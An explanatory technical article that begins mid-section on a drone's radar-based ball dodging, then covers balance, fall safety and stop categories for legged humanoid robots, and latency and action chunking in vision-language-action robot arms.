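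The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor and all 39 outdoor attempts. Even with no failures in 59 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. The indoor flights also used only the basketball, chosen because it triggered dodges at the highest rate. With the drone fixed in place, the software triggered a dodge for 89% of all throws, but for only 70% of tennis balls thrown through smoke. Smoke and darkness completely hid the ball from an ordinary camera.

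Radar noise forces the drone to dodge more widely. The radar's average position error reached 0.93 m in one direction, more than the 0.8 m the drone has to clear, so the controller adds another metre of clearance. To prevent false alarms, the software also ignores everything moving over the ground at less than 1 m/s. The software triggered no needless dodges in the tests, but this filter removes trees, walls and, as Mandaokar and Rinner note, people walking slowly.

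## Robots that balance: when stopping causes a fall

A train or a car stays upright after an emergency stop, but a two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. Even when the robot seems to stand still, its controller is constantly correcting small errors. A late correction or the wrong kind of stop can make it fall.

### A pendulum standing on its end

The usual simple model of a standing robot is an inverted pendulum, a mass on top of a light rod of length l that pivots at the ankle. When the mass is a small distance x out of balance, gravity accelerates it farther away at (g/l)x, where g is 9.81 m/s². The error soon grows in proportion to e^(pt), with

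p = √(g/l)

If the mass sits 1 m above the ankle, roughly as on an adult-sized robot, p is 3.13 per second and the error doubles every 0.22 s. At a height of 0.25 m, it doubles every 0.11 s. *Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* (2020) measures time in units of the pendulum's own time scale, so it treats a shorter pendulum as equivalent to a longer delay.

A simple controller that can hold the pendulum up uses proportional-derivative feedback. It pushes back with an acceleration of k times the position error plus d times the speed. If its measurements are τ seconds old, slow movements of the pendulum approximately obey

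(1 + kτ²/2 − dτ) × acceleration + (d − kτ) × speed + (k − p²) × position = 0

This has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring with friction, and the pendulum settles only if all three brackets are positive. So k must exceed p², or gravity wins. The speed term d must exceed kτ, because reacting to an old position feeds the swing and the speed term has to cancel that. But d can't be too large either, since a strong reaction to an old speed makes the pendulum overshoot. The three conditions are compatible only if p²τ² is less than 2, which means

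τ < √(2l/g)

*Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the same limit for the equation without the approximation. The limit is 0.45 s for the 1 m pendulum and 0.23 s for the 0.25 m pendulum.

Anyone can estimate the limit for a real stick by hanging it from one end and timing a full swing. According to *Virtual stick balancing*, the critical delay is that time divided by π√2, or about 4.4. For a uniform stick of length L, this is √(4L/3g). In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) had 31 people balance a 90 cm stick, for which the critical delay is 0.35 s. For an 18 cm pencil, it is 0.16 s. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 s for the human delay in balancing a stick on a fingertip. A person at the slow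 end of that range could not balance the pencil with this kind of feedback, even with practice.

A robot's delay needs to stay well below the limit, because at the limit no choice of k and d leaves any margin. Åström and Murray's rule that p times the delay should stay below 0.3 limits the delay for the 1 m pendulum to about 0.1 s, less than a quarter of the theoretical maximum.

### How far it can lean

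The delay limit assumes that the robot can push with unlimited force, but it can only push against the ground under its feet. If it leans forward, the ankle motors shift the pressure towards the toes. Once all the pressure is there, more torque only lifts the heel.

Position alone doesn't tell whether the robot can recover, since a robot that is leaning forward but already swinging back may be fine. Position and speed can be combined into one error:

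z = x + v/p

If c is the point under the foot where the pressure is centred, z changes at the rate p(z − c). The controller can bring z back only by moving c beyond it. With 10 cm of foot in front of the ankle, the largest recoverable error z_max is 10 cm. If nothing corrects an initial error z₀, it grows to z_max in (1/p) ln(z_max/z₀). The correction has to take effect before then, so the time left to start one is

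(1/p) ln(z_max/z₀) − τ

Take l = 1 m, z₀ = 2 cm and a latency of 0.2 s. The error reaches 10 cm after 0.51 s, and 0.31 s remains. A push that gives the robot a speed of just 6 cm/s is enough to produce such an error. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Time left to start a correction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 s |
| Latency of 0.1 s instead of 0.2 s | 0.41 s |
| Initial error of 4 cm instead of 2 cm | 0.09 s |
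| Largest recoverable error of 20 cm instead of 10 cm | 0.54 s |
| Pendulum of 0.25 m instead of 1 m | 0.06 s |

The error doubles every 0.22 s, so doubling the support gives the robot only 0.22 s more. A stronger robot or one with larger feet has less extra time than you would expect from its build. With a latency of 0.2 s, a robot whose initial error exceeds 5.3 cm loses its balance before the correction begins.

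The robot can still take a step, which moves its support. If it presses on its toes during a step that reaches 50 cm and takes 0.4 s, only the part of the error beyond the toes grows, by a factor of 3.5. Ignoring latency, the step raises the largest recoverable error from 10 cm to about 21 cm. A second step can help again if there is free floor for it.

The intervention window closes when no push or step can prevent the fall, because the fall itself counts as the harm. The robot hasn't hit the ground yet, so a command can still change how it lands.

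### What prediction can recover

The controller can predict the robot's current state by taking the last measured state and adding the effect of every command issued since. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* models human balancing this way, with a term that sums the commands from the last τ seconds. With a perfect model, an exactly known delay and no disturbance, the controller works as if there were no delay, and the limit of √(2l/g) no longer applies.

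The classic version is the Smith predictor, from the 1950s. It runs a delay-free model of the machine alongside the real one and corrects for the difference between them. In its original form, it doesn't work for a machine that is unstable on its own, because any mismatch grows as e^(pt) inside the predictor. A balancing robot has to restart the prediction from fresh measurements instead.

Model predictive control plans further ahead. In each control cycle, the software computes the best series of future commands, sends the first one and starts again. It can start from the predicted state and account for the size of the foot and the strength of the motors, so it may command a step while a simpler controller is still pressing on the toes. The length of the foot still limits how much the robot can correct its balance without stepping.

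A predictor also can't account for a push that the sensors haven't reported yet. During a latency of 0.2 s, the error from that push grows by a factor of 1.9, so the 5.3 cm limit holds for a robot on fixed feet even with perfect prediction. Measurement errors grow just as fast. If the measured z is off by 5 mm, the prediction is off by 9 mm after 0.2 s and by 11 cm after 1 s, which is more than the robot in the example can recover from.

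The delay itself can also change. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, made a simulated robot fall using six kinds of disturbance, including delays of up to 0.2 s between observation and action. The robot, a Unitree G1, is a small humanoid with hips about 0.7 m above the ground, so the theoretical limit on its delay is about 0.38 s. A delay of about half that can thus contribute to a fall if the walking controller doesn't account for it.

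### Which stop button?

Machine safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on. Only categories 0 and 1 may serve as emergency stops.

An arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes, but a standing robot collapses when a category 0 stop cuts its power. A category 2 stop keeps it upright, but its motors must keep making corrections, and a controller fault can still topple it onto someone who has come to help. The remaining option is a category 1 stop, in which a legged robot must sit, kneel or otherwise reach a posture it can hold without power before the power is cut.

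Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a category 1 stop among the safety features added to Digit, a two-legged robot that carries bins in warehouses. In this type of stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling, according to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

A gentle stop in which a robot lowers its hips by 0.4 m, accelerating and then braking at 3 m/s² (assumed figures), takes 0.73 s. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.1 m in that time. Even a free fall of 0.4 m takes 0.29 s. The robot also needs working legs and balance software to sit down, so a category 1 stop is least dependable when a fault in either one is the reason for the emergency.

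A short power failure doesn't always make a robot fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a G1 regaining its balance after 0.5 s without motor torque. This is plausible under the pendulum model, in which an error grows 6.5-fold in half a second at a height of 0.7 m. A robot that starts within 1.5 cm of perfect balance would still be within 10 cm afterwards. However, the model assumes stiff legs, and without torque the knees may buckle first. One demonstration also doesn't show how often the recovery works.

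### Kneeling when somebody comes near

In September 2026, Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, a humanoid robot that can lower itself as a routine precaution. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers. Digit 5 detects people nearby and stops or sits if needed to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also step aside or stand still. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

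A robot that kneels when no one is near loses a few seconds of work, so its designers can have it act early and accept more false alarms than the designers of a car's emergency brake can. A kneeling robot also has a shorter distance to fall. The video shows the intended behavior but doesn't give the rate at which the robot fails to detect people. However, Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger risk near people than similar machines on wheels.

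Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is adding a stop control that a supervisor carries. The supervisor can use it to stop a robot that is walking steadily towards the wrong place, but not to save one that is already tipping over, because an attentive person needs about a second to react and the robot in the example had 0.31 s.

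### Predicting a fall

If a robot can't avoid a fall, it can use the time before impact to protect itself, but it first has to detect that it can no longer recover. Meng and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this from the robot's tilt, rotation speed and joint movements. They trained it on 81,920 simulated runs in which they pushed the robot, tripped it, made its feet slip or disturbed its sensors and motors.

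No one can mark the exact moment at which a stumble becomes a fall, so the researchers didn't try. They labelled the first two thirds of the time before impact as safe and a short final stretch as falling, and left out everything in between. The length of that final stretch determines how early the network gives its warning:

| Final stretch labelled as falling | Stable states misread as falling | Average warning before impact |
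|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

An earlier warning means more false alarms. When the researchers kept the ambiguous stretch and labelled it as falling too, the warning came 1.22 s before impact, but the network misclassified 4.1% of stable states as falling.

The network makes 50 judgements a second, so even a 0.06% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every 33 s if its errors were independent. The true rate in calm walking is probably far lower, because errors cluster around stumbles, which were common in the test runs, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much lower. A false alarm switches off the walking controller and starts a protective fall, which could put a robot on the ground that would have stayed up. In push tests on the real G1, the network raised no false alarms.

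At 50 commands a second, a warning of 0.41 s gives the robot about 20 commands before it hits the ground.

### Falling well

People use practised reflexes when they fall, but a robot can't simply copy them. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people, whose tissue is soft and heals, will injure an arm to protect the head. A robot's rigid parts absorb little of the shock, and one broken wrist can put the whole machine out of service.

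Meng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. The score penalised hard impacts and overloaded joints, with a weight for the head and hands 1,000 times that for the lower legs. They then compared the result with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response to the fall | Mean peak contact force | Mean peak joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
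|---|---|---|---|
| Walking controller keeps running | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Robot holds a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Joints only resist movement (damping) | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| Learned protective fall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

Trying to keep walking was the worst choice. Much of the 68% cut in contact force that Meng and colleagues report comes from using it as the baseline. Compared with damping, which an engineer could switch on without any training, their method cuts the force by 59%.

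They also tested the method on a real G1, pushing it, tripping it as it ran at 3 m/s and making it misstep off a 30 cm platform. The robot braced itself on its elbows and flipped its hands up out of the way. Its peak impulse (force multiplied by time, measured over 100 ms) was 22% lower than with damping. The simulation showed a similar 18% cut in peak impulse, measured over a single time step, though the simulated forces suggested a larger gain. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and not on stairs, where a fall does the most damage.

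Xu and colleagues avoid the switch between walking and falling by using one controller to keep the robot upright, soften a fall and get the robot up again. They trained it on five recordings of people falling and getting up, which they extended in simulation. Training on complete falls alone would have taught the robot to go down at every stumble, so they also joined the start of a fall to a later part of the recovery to give it examples of catching itself. This should make a wrong prediction less serious, since the robot never has to commit to falling.

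In the simulations, going limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of all the responses compared. This is strong evidence against a category 0 stop for a standing robot, at least if the aim is to protect the robot itself. It is less certain that the new controller is better at getting the robot back up. On a real mat, both the new controller and the manufacturer's routine succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts. On a slippery surface, the new controller succeeded in 8 of 10 and the manufacturer's routine in 7 of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

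Both groups trained their robots to protect themselves, not people nearby. A robot that throws out its elbows or twists its waist by 180 degrees may protect its camera but hit somebody. The G1 weighs only about 35 kg, while full-scale humanoids weigh up to 80 kg, according to Meng and colleagues. A controller for a shared workplace would need to detect where people are and direct the robot's fall away from them, but neither method uses a camera.

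### A crash in Beijing

In August 2026 a humanoid robot crashed during a test run at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. In *Humanoid robot loses control during the race*, Williams (2026) describes a video of the robot picking up too much speed, failing to stop or turn, hitting a protective barrier and falling backwards with sparks coming from its waist. In *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, Landymore (2026) reports what appears to be the same crash. Neither account establishes whether the software, a motor or the stop command failed.

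Even a robot with no faults can't stop instantly from a run. To slow down, it has to put its feet on the ground ahead of its centre of mass, and its deceleration is p² times that distance, where p² is gravitational acceleration divided by the height of the centre of mass. With the feet 30 cm ahead on average and the centre of mass 1 m up, it slows at 2.9 m/s². Stopping from 3 m/s then takes about a second and 1.5 m of clear floor.

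### A safety standard still in draft

No published international standard yet covers these hazards specifically. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing one, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels.

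The catalogue of ISS, Serbia's standards institute, shows *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, open for comments from the committee's members. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the ISO working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. The group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This avoids fixing one stopping method too early, but it makes the choice of tests more important.

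The draft covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out homes, as well as robots whose speed and direction a remote operator controls. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. Agility intends to ship Digit 5 in 2027, probably before the first part is finished, so its first customers would have to judge the robot's safety without that part.

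Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems for learning from failures (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). iMerit has a commercial interest in that kind of work, but the article's point about homes is sound, because children, pets and clutter take up the free floor that a robot needs for a recovery step or a controlled fall.

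China is preparing its own rules. A draft plan in August proposed at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the industry ministry announced plans for mandatory national standards, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety, according to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The public can comment from 3 to 9 December on whether the ministry should start writing them.

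## Robot arms run by learned models: actions already committed

A balancing robot's controller computes a new command many times a second and sends it straight to the motors. Many newer robot arms run on learned models that are too large to do this as quickly. One computation often takes a tenth of a second or more, while the arm needs its next command within a few hundredths of a second. The model therefore computes a series of movements at once, and the arm carries out some of them before newer commands can arrive.

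These models, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take in camera images, an instruction in ordinary words and the positions of the robot's joints, and output movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, often steered by a person. An arm run by a VLA can fold laundry or clear a table without anyone having programmed the movements.

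Larger models generally take longer to run. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give figures for two well-known ones. π0, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), needs 46 ms on a fast graphics card to process its input before it starts generating movements. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, needed 321 ms even after researchers had tuned it for speed. Both times are longer than the 20 ms between commands for an arm that takes 50 a second.

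An action chunk is a series of movements produced by one computation. In π0.5, the successor to π0, a chunk contains 50 movements and lasts one second. Chunks let the model run less often, and they also keep the motion consistent. There are usually several good ways to reach for a cup, and a model that chose again every 20 ms could start to the left of an obstacle and then switch to the right. However, the arm doesn't respond to anything new while it carries out a chunk, whereas model predictive control makes a new plan after every command.

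### Why the first actions of a chunk come too late

Engineers express the inference delay in control steps:

d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋

Here δ is the time from the camera picture to the finished chunk, Δt is the length of one control step, and the brackets mean rounding down. On a mobile robot, Black and colleagues measured 97 ms for the model, 21 ms for the network, 11 ms for resizing the pictures and 10 ms for everything else. The total of 139 ms is 6.95 steps of 20 ms, so d is 6.

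Suppose the model receives a picture at step 0 and computes movements for steps 0 to 49. If step 6 is due by the time it finishes, the software throws away the movements for steps 0 to 5 because those steps have already passed.

While the model computes the next chunk, the arm can stand still, which engineers call synchronous inference. The picture then stays roughly valid as long as nothing else in the scene moves. In asynchronous inference, the arm instead continues with the previous chunk and carries out six of its movements at steps 0 to 5. These six movements are the committed prefix. Their exact values are available to the software, but the model's current computation cannot change them.

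Continuing without a pause has two drawbacks. First, the new chunk is based on an old picture. *DEFLECT* (2026) gives the example of a robot that releases pellets where a vial used to be, because the vial moved after the camera took the picture. Second, the two chunks may not fit together. Black and colleagues describe a case in which the old chunk passes above an obstacle and the new one below it. Switching abruptly between them requires an acceleration the robot never encountered in training. Averaging them gives a smoother path but can lead the robot towards the obstacle.

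### Real-time chunking, step by step

Black and colleagues adapted their method, real-time chunking, from image editing, where a model can fill in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. Real-time chunking holds fixed the movements the arm is about to make and has the model generate later movements that fit them.

Let H be the length of a chunk and s the number of movements the arm makes between the start of one computation and the start of the next. After s movements, the software takes a new picture and starts computing. It looks up the last ten delays and assumes that the longest of them will recur. For a chunk of 16 movements with d = 4 and s = 5, the new chunk has three parts:

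| Movements in the new chunk | Weight of the old chunk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 (d) | 1 | Frozen, because the arm will make them before the new chunk is ready |
| Next 7 (H − s − d) | Fades from 0.71 to 0.01 | May change, more freely the later they come |
| Last 5 (s) | 0 | Generated afresh, because the old chunk doesn't reach this far |

If i is the position in the chunk, counted from 0, the weight in the middle part is

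c(e^c − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

The weights are applied while the model generates the chunk. Models of this type start from random numbers and turn them into a movement over several rounds, five in these experiments. In each round, real-time chunking estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old chunk, multiplies the differences by the weights and uses the result to steer the next round closer to the old chunk. Black and colleagues capped the strength of this correction because, with only five rounds, a strong correction made the chunks diverge. The method needs no retraining, but it increases the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

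If only a short prefix is frozen, it gives the model little guidance, and the new chunk may still switch to another strategy right after it. The fading middle part makes such a switch less likely.

The method works only if

d ≤ s ≤ H − d

The arm makes s movements between the start of one computation and the start of the next, and d movements while a computation runs. For one computation to finish before the next begins, s must be at least d. The arm will also run out of movements if s + d is more than the number in a chunk. With chunks of 50 movements and a delay of 6, s can be anywhere from 6 to 44.

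### The longest wait after a surprise

Suppose somebody moves the cup just after the camera has taken a picture. The computation that has just begun knows nothing of it. The next one starts s steps later, with a picture that shows the cup in its new place, and takes d steps to finish. The longest wait before the surprise can alter the motion is therefore

(s + d)Δt

If the cup moves just before a picture, the wait is only dΔt. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, point out that surprises come at random moments, so every wait between these two limits is equally likely and the average lies halfway. For steps of 20 ms this gives:

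| Delay d | Movements between computations s | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 120 ms | 370 ms | 620 ms |
| 6 | 6 | 120 ms | 180 ms | 240 ms |
| 16 | 25 | 320 ms | 570 ms | 820 ms |
| 16 | 16 | 320 ms | 480 ms | 640 ms |

At d = 6, starting each computation as soon as the last one ends cuts the longest wait by more than half, without a faster model. Real-time chunking also did better the more often it recomputed in the simulations described below. But Black and colleagues set s to at least 25 on the real robots, so the 620 ms applies to their system.

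The intervention window for a planned movement closes when the camera takes the last picture that can still produce a new chunk in time to change that movement. With d = 6 and s = 25, the window closes 120 to 620 ms before the movement. Until then, the movement can be changed without penalty.

The true wait is somewhat longer than the formula gives, because rounding down removes up to one step, and the camera and motors add sensing latency and actuation delay. Real-time chunking also pulls the first movements of the new chunk towards the old plan, so the first response to a surprise may be weak. With d = 6, s = 25 and H = 50, the weight of the old chunk is still 0.88 when the new one takes over, and falls to 0.19 only after another 180 ms.

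### Candles, cables and added delay

Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, on 12 tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. The simulated machines are controlled by force, so they can't hold a position while the model computes, and random errors in their movements require constant correction. Each chunk had 8 movements, and the delay ranged from 0 to 4 steps, the most that the condition on s allows.

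Real-time chunking worked best under delay, and its lead grew as the delay increased. The next-best method, bidirectional decoding, needed much more computing because it generated 64 chunks at a time and picked one that continued the old chunk well. Averaging the overlapping chunks worked badly even with no delay, because the average of two good movements is often a bad one.

The real-world experiments used two-armed robots running π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, the company where all three researchers work. The robots lit a candle with a match, plugged in a network cable, made a bed, folded a shirt, folded a mixed batch of laundry and put dishes in a sink. They made ten attempts at each combination of task, method and delay, for a total of 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time. In some runs the researchers added 100 or 200 ms of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant data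 centre.

With real-time chunking, the added delay did not reduce throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Robots that paused between chunks lost throughput steadily as the delay increased. This loss is expected because a robot that moves for 500 ms and then waits about 90 ms is in motion 85% of the time, but only 63% of the time with 200 ms of added delay. Robots that averaged old and new chunks could not work with any added delay, because their arms swung back and forth violently enough to trigger the built-in protective stop.

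Pauses explain only part of the difference. Even with pauses subtracted from the timings, robots using real-time chunking finished tasks sooner, made fewer mistakes and repeated fewer attempts. Their final scores were much higher in candle lighting, the only task that allowed no second try. Their throughput was higher than that of the pausing robots by a statistically significant margin only with the added delay.

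### Smooth motion is not fast reaction

With 200 ms of added delay, the robot could go 0.82 s without responding to an unexpected event, yet its throughput did not suffer. Throughput is a poor measure of reaction speed in these tasks because a shirt on a table stays where it is, so a plan that is almost a second old still fits it. The experiments show that real-time chunking keeps the motion smooth and accurate under delay, but not that the robot would respond in time if somebody reached for the shirt.

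Lu and colleagues calculated reaction times for π0.5 at 30 commands a second. On a powerful graphics card, the average was 170 ms if the arm paused for each computation and 130 ms if it kept moving. On a cheaper card, the averages were 622 and 470 ms. For the same number of movements per chunk, computing while the arm moves saves on average only half of one computation time, because a new picture still isn't used until the next computation starts.

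Their method, FASTER, shortens the computation for the next movement, which is easier to predict than one a second ahead. An ordinary model refines the whole chunk of movements over about ten rounds before releasing any of it. FASTER finishes the first movement after one round and sends it to the arm while refining the rest. For π0.5, this cut the average reaction time only to 112 ms on the powerful card and 372 ms on the cheaper one, because the model spends most of its time processing the pictures and the instruction. With X-VLA, which spends more time on refinement, the average on the cheaper card fell from 600 to 229 ms.

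Lu and colleagues also had a robot play table tennis. It failed to respond to the ball when run with pauses. With a later version of real-time chunking, it swung the racket more smoothly than with plain switching between chunks, but reacted no sooner. With FASTER, it started the swing earlier, so the racket had time to reach a better angle before hitting the ball.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, report a similar gap. With their method, the robot returned 11 of 20 serves, while the same model returned none with pauses, plain switching or real-time chunking. In a game of hitting pop-up targets, it scored 28.8 hits a round, compared with 11.0 for real-time chunking and 3.2 for pausing.

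Tang and colleagues also claim that their robot reacts up to 11.8 times as fast as one that pauses to compute, based on longest waits of 46 and 546 ms. This overstates what asynchronous computing contributes, because most of the gain comes from recomputing more often. The pausing robot made 25 movements, which took 500 ms, before taking a new observation, while theirs started a new computation as soon as the last one ended. If the pausing robot took a new observation after every two movements, its longest wait would be about 86 ms. That would be impractical, however, because the robot would stand still for more than a third of the time.

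### Planning for where the arm will be

VLASH gives the model the old picture together with the arm's future position, which it calculates by adding the committed movements to the present position. Tang and colleagues found that existing models make little use of the position they receive, so they trained theirs on examples in which the picture stayed the same while the position and the correct movements shifted forward in time. In Kinetix, with a delay of four steps, the model succeeded in 81.7% of runs, compared with 51.2% for plain switching.

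Other groups adapted the training to the delay. Real-time chunking adds computing time, which lengthens the delay it has to bridge. In a December 2025 version, Black and three colleagues moved this work into training by teaching the model to continue from a given prefix. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) measured 403 ms per chunk for this version on an older graphics card, about the same as for the unmodified model, and 470 ms for the original method.

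In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ignore, or mask, errors in the first part of each chunk during training, because the arm will never carry that part out. They vary the length of the masked part so that one model can handle many delays. Later, they also train the model on its own imperfect predictions instead of perfect recordings. In Kinetix with a delay of four steps, masking raised the success rate from about 43% to 64%, and the complete method reached 78%.

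In the hardest of three grasping tasks on a real arm, the robot completed an average of 81% of the stages with Wang and colleagues' method, 75% with real-time chunking, 67% with pausing and 46% with plain switching. Real-time chunking got markedly worse when the researchers added 75 and 150 ms of delay, although its performance had not dropped in Black and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that real-time chunking itself added 55 to 64 ms in Wang and colleagues' system, which used ten rounds of refinement, but only 21 ms in the original system, which used five.

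*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) separates the effect of training from the effect of running without pauses. In its simulated tests, running without pauses did slightly worse on its own than pausing. Training on outdated images, like those the robot would receive in use, then improved results by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

### Predicting the next picture

*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) predicts what the camera will see when the new chunk takes over, as well as where the arm will be. A small additional network takes the old image and the committed movements, shifts the parts of the image that move with the arm, and fills in whatever the arm uncovers. This adds only a few milliseconds and leaves the VLA unchanged.

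They compared the methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with π0.5 and delays of up to 20 steps:

| Method | Success at d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 15 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain switching | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| VLASH (future position) | 88.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| Masked training | 90.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% | 73.9% |
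| FutureRTC (future position and picture) | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

The three earlier methods stay within about six points of plain switching even at the longest delay, which suggests that the old picture was the main problem in these tasks. However, Jiang and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, and new methods tend to do well in tests run by their inventors.

Agouzoul, who had no new method to promote, compared several methods and found no overall winner. On LIBERO with SmolVLA, a small model, real-time chunking was the best method without delay, at about 75%, but fell to about 20% at a delay of 20 steps. Jiang and colleagues report 58.7% for the same method, model, benchmark and delay. Part of the gap probably comes from the settings, because Agouzoul ran all 50 movements in each chunk, while Jiang and colleagues recomputed after 25. This gap of almost 40 points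 is larger than most of the improvements these papers report, so one laboratory's ranking is a weak guide to what will work on another robot. When trained for long delays, VLASH stayed at 55 to 56% in Agouzoul's tests, but it received the arm's true future position, which no real robot has.

Long delays are realistic. Agouzoul lists estimated delays for π0 at 50 commands a second: 2 steps on a computer small enough to mount on the robot, 3 steps on a nearby server over 4G, and 13 steps in a slow, distant data centre. Many of the published gains were measured at shorter delays. *FlashVLA* (2026), for instance, reports 90.6% against 86.9% for VLASH at a delay of one step.

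As with a balancing robot, better prediction does not help with an unexpected event that the sensors haven't yet detected. VLASH and FutureRTC predict ahead from the arm's own committed movements, so the longest wait before the arm reacts to such an event is still (s + d)Δt.

### Shortening the wait

In *PACT-VLA* (2026), the model generates several candidate chunks from the old picture while the old chunk runs. Just before one of them takes over, the software takes a newer picture and picks the candidate that suits it best. In Kinetix, at a delay of four steps, this beat real-time chunking by 15.0 percentage points. The arm can respond to something that happened during the computation, provided one of the candidates suits the new situation. Choosing among five ways of picking up a cup doesn't help if the cup is gone.

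*React When You Need To* (2026) proposes letting events in the scene trigger the model's computations. It notes that existing methods run the model continuously or on a fixed schedule, regardless of what happens. With d = 6 and s = 25, an immediate trigger would cut the longest wait from 620 ms to 120 ms if the model is idle, or to just under 240 ms if it first has to finish a computation. This assumes that a fast detector that needs little compute can recognise which changes matter. A trigger that is too sensitive would keep running the model for irrelevant changes, such as shadows.

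A method called A2C2 can alter movements in the committed prefix, which the large model can no longer change. A second, much smaller and faster network processes the newest image at every step and adjusts each movement just before the arm makes it. Agouzoul measured about 7 ms per adjustment, which fits into a 20 ms step. In Kinetix, A2C2 kept the success rate above 90% at a delay of eight steps, where plain switching fell below 40%. But the small network learns to correct the difference between the large model's movements and those in the recordings. Its success in these simulations is evidence that it can correct a slightly wrong grasp, but doesn't show that it would pull the arm away from a person.

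### When the delay is longer than expected

Every method that relies on a committed prefix requires an estimate of the prefix's length. *World Action Models in Real Time* (Cai, Liu and Rong, 2026) shows the effects of a wrong estimate on a two-armed robot. The robot's model was slow because it predicted video along with movements, and the typical delay was eight steps of 100 ms each. If a chunk arrives later than expected, the controller enters it at a point that doesn't match the arm's actual position, and the arm jumps. Blending old and new movements can't repair this. If the chunk arrives early, the effect is usually mild.

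Cai and colleagues set the estimate to the median of the measured delays. As many as half of all computations can take longer than the median, so this choice risks the jumps they warn about. Black and colleagues' rule of assuming the longest of the last ten delays is safer. It usually makes the prefix longer than necessary, but a prefix that is too long does much less harm than one that is too short.

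In a task with objects on a moving conveyor belt, Cai and colleagues' robot scored 96 out of 100 with a model trained to continue from a prefix and 30 with the original real-time chunking. With pauses, it scored 20 because it couldn't follow the objects while it stood still. When the task was to fit a block into a slot, where nothing moves by itself, the robot scored 72.5 with pauses and 70 with the prefix-trained model. Mixing the old and new movements during generation gave the smoothest motion but a score of only 27.5, since a compromise between two positions misses the slot. Each score is an average of only five attempts.

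Real-time chunking failed on this robot because it didn't make the new chunk match the frozen movements. The length of the frozen prefix alone can't explain the failure, because the prefix took up a third of the chunk, about the same share as in Black and colleagues' successful tests with 200 ms of added delay. The two groups used different models and robots, and the disagreement between their results remains unresolved.

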